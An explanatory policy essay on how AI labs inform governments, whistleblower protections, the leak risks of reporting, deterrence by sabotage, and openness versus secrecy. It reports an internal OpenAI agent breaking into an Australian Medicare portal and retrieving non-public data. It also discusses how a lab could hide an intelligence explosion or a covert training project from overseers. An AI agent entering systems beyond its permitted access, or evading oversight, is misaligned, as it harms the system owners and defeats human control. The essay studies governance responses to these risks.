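An incident in Australia gives some idea of how well labs inform governments when they don't have to. Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

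OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing a huge number of past agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Of the 92 days of delay, about 54 passed before OpenAI documented the breach, another 29 before it told Australia, and the last nine inside the Australian government. A rule like California's, which allows 15 days from discovery, would have shortened the delay by about two weeks, and New York's 72-hour limit would have shortened it by almost four. Neither rule would have reduced the first 54 days. A better contact point in Canberra would have helped with the last nine.

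The existing laws probably would not have applied to the Medicare breach, the event Australia most wanted to hear about. SB 53 mostly defines critical safety incidents by deaths, injuries or a much greater risk of catastrophe, and the reports go to California. Nobody was hurt in the breach, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI took "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He dated the breach to July 18, a month later than the released documents do. OpenAI said that its models had acted in ways it did not intend. Its email had described the vulnerability, reported no evidence of access to patient records and offered a briefing, but the minister for government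 services said officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on September 22.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI delayed in order to keep the incident from rivals, and the case involves a breach rather than a training run. But it counts against relying on goodwill alone, because a company can leave a government uninformed for months without intending to. Australia's own agencies had not detected the intrusion, so the government had no other way to learn of it before the email.

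### Three dismissals and a dispute over METR

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had all posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. The dispute involves METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how a group of the company's agents in July broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

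OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no more specific reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three dismissed researchers say they were punished for being outspoken, which OpenAI disputes. The researchers believe that OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring,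 and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share information the company is entitled to protect. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used one as a pretext.

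Either way, the case shows a weakness in replacing public signs with private evaluators. The company controls both the evaluator's access and the jobs of the people who answer its questions. A written agreement could reduce the problem by listing what the evaluator may receive, who decides in doubtful cases, and how quickly they must decide. Employees would then know before a conversation which facts they may discuss. For example, a lab might let them describe an agent's behavior in full but not disclose the model's training method or the date of the next run.

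### Protection for people who report

Baker and colleagues write that it is unclear how well whistleblower programs would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards.

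The definition leaves out many people who would notice an undeclared training run, such as the technician who installs the chips or the engineer who schedules jobs on them. The list of recipients also leaves out private evaluators, so the law would not clearly have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, even if safety researchers count as eligible employees.

The EU's formal protections are broader. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations, and it protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. It is less certain how much the directive could help someone whose employer dismisses them in San Francisco.

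The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal law, gives people, including contractors, immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect their jobs, and it would not cover a report about conduct that is dangerous but legal.

Compartmentalization makes it harder to keep the government informed, because when each person knows only one part of a project, few employees can see that the parts together break a rule. A lab that adopts strict compartments should give a small safety team access across them, and tell every employee in writing that confidentiality rules do not prevent reports to the authorities. Allowing these reports sacrifices little secrecy, since officials don't have to publish them.

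### When the government leaks

Labs can object that a secret is safest if the government never has it. The suspected Chinese breach of US agencies in December 2026 makes this a serious concern, and hackers have breached even systems built for protected information. In January 2024, they got into a CISA system that held security plans and vulnerability assessments for chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files but warned companies that they might have accessed them.

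The relevant question is how much risk one more copy adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that a run's start date will leak from the lab, its landlord or its suppliers, and a 3 percent chance that it will leak from the government. If the two are independent, the total chance is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97) = 0.127

Telling the government then raises the risk from 10 percent to about 13 percent. That increase may be acceptable for the sake of oversight when the secret is a start date. There is less reason to share the training method, because officials rarely need its full details to know where or when a run takes place.

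A national register would also be a more attractive target for spies than any one lab's schedule, because stealing it would expose every lab's plans. Officials could limit the damage from a theft by asking for the quarter of a training run rather than the day, storing each lab's details separately, and deleting them after the model is released. They could also read the most sensitive documents at the lab and take away only their own conclusions.

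The objection is strongest against vague requests for everything a lab knows. It is weaker against a short notice giving the site, expected compute and rough start date, because several suppliers often already hold much of that information and protect it less well than a government can.

### Labs that answer to several governments

OpenAI is based in California, sells its models in Europe and had to explain itself to Australia, which plans its own AI safety legislation for 2027. A lab like this could soon send similar reports to six authorities, each of which sets its own deadline and must secure its own computers. If each authority independently had a 3 percent chance of leaking the date, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17 percent.

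Governments could avoid some of this duplication by accepting each other's reports. SB 53 lets California recognize a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, so that one incident report would satisfy both, but there must first be a suitable federal rule. The EU can exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if it has an agreement with them that adequately protects the information.

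Different governments also need different facts. A lab's home government has the strongest claim to know where and when a large run will take place, because it has to protect the site and can inspect it. Australia needed to hear quickly that an agent had entered its systems, but it did not need OpenAI's training schedule. A country where a lab sells its models needs test results and incident reports more than the address of a training site.

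This division works less well when governments distrust each other. The United States might not want an American lab to describe its physical security to foreign officials, and those officials might not accept an American assurance that the model is safe. Hashed records and sealed meters would be most useful in this situation because they could let officials confirm a few facts without revealing the rest. No two governments have yet agreed to use them for AI.

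## Whether concealment makes AI development safer

A lab that hides its training dates and methods makes theft harder, but it also leaves other labs and countries guessing how far ahead it is. People who study AI strategy disagree about which effect matters more, partly because they have different secrets in mind.

### The case for hiding

The most direct argument for concealment is that it helps prevent theft. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 blog post, considers AI systems good enough to speed up AI research dramatically. A state that stole one could quickly close the gap with the leading lab if it had enough chips to run it. Hiding the site and dates of a training run makes both theft and sabotage harder to plan.

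The post also gives a competitive reason for concealment. If rivals learn that a lab is pulling ahead, they may race harder because they expect the winner to take everything. If the lab hides its progress, rivals don't know how fast they would have to move to keep up.

Secrecy can also make a release easier to delay. Suppose a lab has promised a model for June, and in May its testers find a serious safety problem. Investors and rivals may take a postponement as a sign of technical failure. If the lab never announced a date, it can spend two more months on the problem without looking weak. But the same secrecy would also let the lab release the model without doing that extra work, and without anyone noticing.

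### What a simple race model shows

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice*, and later Emery-Xu, Park and Trager used game theory to ask whether knowing a rival's progress raises or lowers risk. The Armstrong model is simple enough to work through. In the version here, each of two labs has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a lab down, so the lab with the higher score wins:

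score = capability − safety

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Each lab values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other lab's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

Suppose both labs know that one leads by a gap *d*, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The other lab can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. This pays only if *s* − *d* is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore avoid being overtaken with a safety level of up to:

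s = d / e, or 1 if d is larger than e

With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.2, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With a gap of 0.6, the chance falls to 40 percent. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities at the model's equilibrium, where neither lab gains if it alone changes its choice.

| What each lab knows | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
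|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, and the first row, where labs don't know even their own progress, is the safest. But real labs know a good deal about their own progress, so OPSEC can only move them from the third row, where they also know their rivals' progress, to the second, where they don't. That move makes no difference to the risk at full enmity and increases it at half enmity. A lab that is far ahead has time to be careful, but if it can't see its lead, it has to hurry in case the race is close.

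The percentages are not forecasts. In the model there is only one winner, and the labs can't sign agreements or attack each other.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would attack a rival that seemed about to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain). They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Attacks would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks and physical strikes. A state that expected such attacks would hesitate to bid for dominance.

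Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. To deter it, a state must be able to detect it and tell it apart from ordinary work, such as running a chatbot. For this, they would rely first on espionage, and later on inspections and on tools that check a project without revealing its code.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could see enough of each other's AI work for deterrence to succeed. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that the work is spread over many labs. He adds that a spy who can monitor a project may be able to steal from it. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service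 and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or it might miss a better algorithm, as many officials missed DeepSeek's advance before January 2025. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training compute supports Arnold's point about chips and data centers.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why poor visibility is dangerous. Suppose a state thinks that a rival's superintelligence would harm it ten times as much as the conflict that a successful strike would start. To minimize expected harm, it should strike if the chance that a project is close to superintelligence is above 10 percent. If it can see nothing and guesses 15 percent, it strikes, though the project is probably harmless. Now suppose an inspection finds evidence that is ten times as likely at a harmless site as at one close to superintelligence. The odds that the project is close fall from 0.176 to 0.018, a probability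 of less than 2 percent, and the state holds back.

Visibility therefore protects harmless projects but exposes dangerous ones, which gives the owner of a dangerous project a strong reason to hide it. Arnold adds that a state might even spread false information to seem further behind than it is. This would be rational for the state but would make the arrangement less stable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to respond. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise limit. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and no rival has tested it.

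Their first reply is fair, but it doesn't make the problem smaller. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out a circularity that is harder to answer. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they don't know when to carry out the threat. The essay also argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. In the tabletop exercises its author had seen, which are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. The essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, because outsiders can monitor these more easily.

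Critics also object to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line, the nuclear attack itself. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognize when a rival is approaching the threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the threat works only if the important decision-makers on each side already believe in it. It accepts that the risk of escalation also rises in an open race.

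Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates a chance of about 25 percent that deterrence will slow AI by at least six months. That figure multiplies a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China would then attack AI projects effectively enough to cause such a delay, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. These are one person's judgments, but they show that the delay depends on three uncertain conditions all being met.

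Deterrence also conflicts with the security plans that labs and governments are now making. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to keep out criminals and terrorists but let rival states see and sabotage the project. That is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale for insights. Delaney writes that people who prefer deterrence to an American race might therefore advise against pursuing level 5, the SL5 Task Force's goal. But a state that can see inside a level 3 lab can probably also take the weights.

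### An advance that nobody outside can see

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they soon surpass people in every important field. A lab could try to hide one from the public, its rivals and even its own government. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* calls this somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning. The post suggests that a lab might hide one because it fears theft, competition, or officials slowing it down or nationalizing it.

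The post takes several objections seriously. Such a project would need huge data centers, but most of the construction would happen before the explosion began, and a data center running AI researchers looks much like one that serves customers. The project would also need a lot of money. The cost is very uncertain, but the post's main case is $10 billion to $100 billion, which a lab might raise while selling weaker models. Another objection is that too many employees would know, though fewer would need to if AI systems did most of the work. Foreign spies might still find out.

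An employee could still raise the alarm, but the public might dismiss a claim like *our AI is speeding up research enormously* as the usual hype. A commenter on the post argued that a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal papers or records of the model at work. The author became somewhat more optimistic that whistleblowers could make a credible case.

Another reader doubted that progress would jump suddenly. The author replied that progress might be smooth inside a lab and still look sudden from outside. If a lab releases a model every six months and its internal progress doubles in speed between releases, the public sees steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, and learns about the largest only after it has happened.

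To detect a secret intelligence explosion, outsiders would need to know how much computing power a lab gives its own AI researchers and how capable its internal models are, and satellites can't show either. Anthropic's figures on how it allocates its computing power would help outsiders estimate the researchers' share, if someone can check them.

### The case for open research

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends far more openness. It describes how the United States and China could regulate AI together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under its "Plan A," labs would publish their training code and algorithms so that scientists and both governments could object to anything dangerous.

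An essay by a METR employee on the blog Planned Obsolescence supports this idea with experience from a report about AI risk. METR had to connect each question it asked the labs to a specific danger, so it could not simply ask them to "describe your training process in detail." For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the answers, because the companies could redact them before publication. When outside researchers saw the material, they raised considerations that the group had missed, which they could have done from the first day if the research had been open.

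The essay acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. It predicts that the world will settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

AI companies have published their methods before. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed research on the effects of scale in 2022. But both companies did this voluntarily, when much less money was at stake.

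*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, argues that openness would slow the race, because no company could profit for long from an invention that others can copy. The opposing argument is that secrecy slows rivals because they can't see how fast they need to move to keep up. Both could be true, since secrecy may discourage a rival that doesn't know how much is possible, and openness removes much of the profit from inventing something first. But openness also reduces the reward for safety research, which competitors could copy too, so the co-author proposes large public subsidies for it.

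The co-author compares three systems. Under filtered transparency, the middle one in strictness, isolated auditors see everything but pass on only agreed safety information. Under algorithmic security, the strictest, the auditors can send out almost nothing. The estimates assume that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and half from the computing stored in the weights.

| System | Algorithmic progress leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information reaching the public |
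|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The post labels the first column of percentages as progress defended, but its totals are correct only if the column shows progress leaked. If the post's guesses are right, moving from the middle system to full transparency leaks another 14 percentage points of progress but gives the public another 50 points of safety information.

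### What a hidden project could do

Openness would also help anyone who trains a model in secret. In Plan A, the United States and China register nearly all their chips and inspect each other's data centers. The co-author gives a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could still divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing, and thinks an American project would probably be similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives a more pessimistic figure of 1.5 percent, but reports that even this much would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

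In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research, so the project has about 0.5% as much computing power as the open research effort. It also can't easily grow, because inspectors watch the supply of new chips.

A project with 500,000 H100s might still train models like those of 2026 within weeks, using published methods. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips would perform 10^26 operations in about six days, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than that in training. Whether such a project is dangerous depends on how far everyone else has advanced by then.

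The number of chips is realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. These chips are probably spread among many buyers, though, and a secret project would have to bring them together.

The greatest danger would be a much more efficient algorithm. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted to limit advanced methods to researchers with security clearances and place American and Chinese officials in each other's labs. Another replied that both governments would then know of any breakthrough and could secretly use it. Plan A would restrict new algorithms and make most progress come from more chips, which inspectors can count.

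The co-author estimates a risk of about 20 percent that a hidden project overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force the other side to react. A colleague gives a 50 percent chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. By these estimates, the agreement is more likely to end because of a public dispute than because of a hidden project.

To discourage cheating, Plan A would put American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily destroy them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that this works only if each side detects violations quickly and reliably. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, supports letting the public know how labs train AI but raises the concern that the inspections would let governments see almost everything people do with AI. In the discussion that followed,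 the reviewer pointed out that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but warning of an AI breakthrough might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

The people who wrote the scenario give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

### Which facts to hide and which to show

Considering each secret separately makes much of the dispute easier to settle. The second column is a judgment based on the arguments above.

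| Information | Main effect of hiding it | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Prevents theft | Very little, since even total research transparency keeps them locked away |
| Security details | Protects against thieves and saboteurs | Whether rival states should be able to get in |
| Methods | Keeps them from hidden projects and rivals | Whether outside scientists need them to judge safety |
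| Exact dates of a run | Makes theft and sabotage harder to time | How soon afterward to reveal them |
| Existence and scale of large runs | Leaves rivals to assume the worst | Whether scale still indicates capability |
| Internal models and computing used for AI research | Could hide an intelligence explosion | Whether the news would calm rivals or make them race harder |

Methods are the hardest case. The AI Futures Project would publish them because it expects algorithmic progress to be slow and hidden projects to be small. Someone who expects a single new algorithm to make a few thousand chips dangerous should want to keep methods secret. No evidence settles which view is right, so it makes sense to start by letting auditors read the methods but not publish them.

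The scale of a run is easier to separate from its exact dates. Each quarter, a lab could announce roughly how much computing its largest run used, and where it has that much capacity, without saying what day the weights will be finished. A rival state could then rule out some of its worst fears, and a thief would learn little about when to try to steal the weights.
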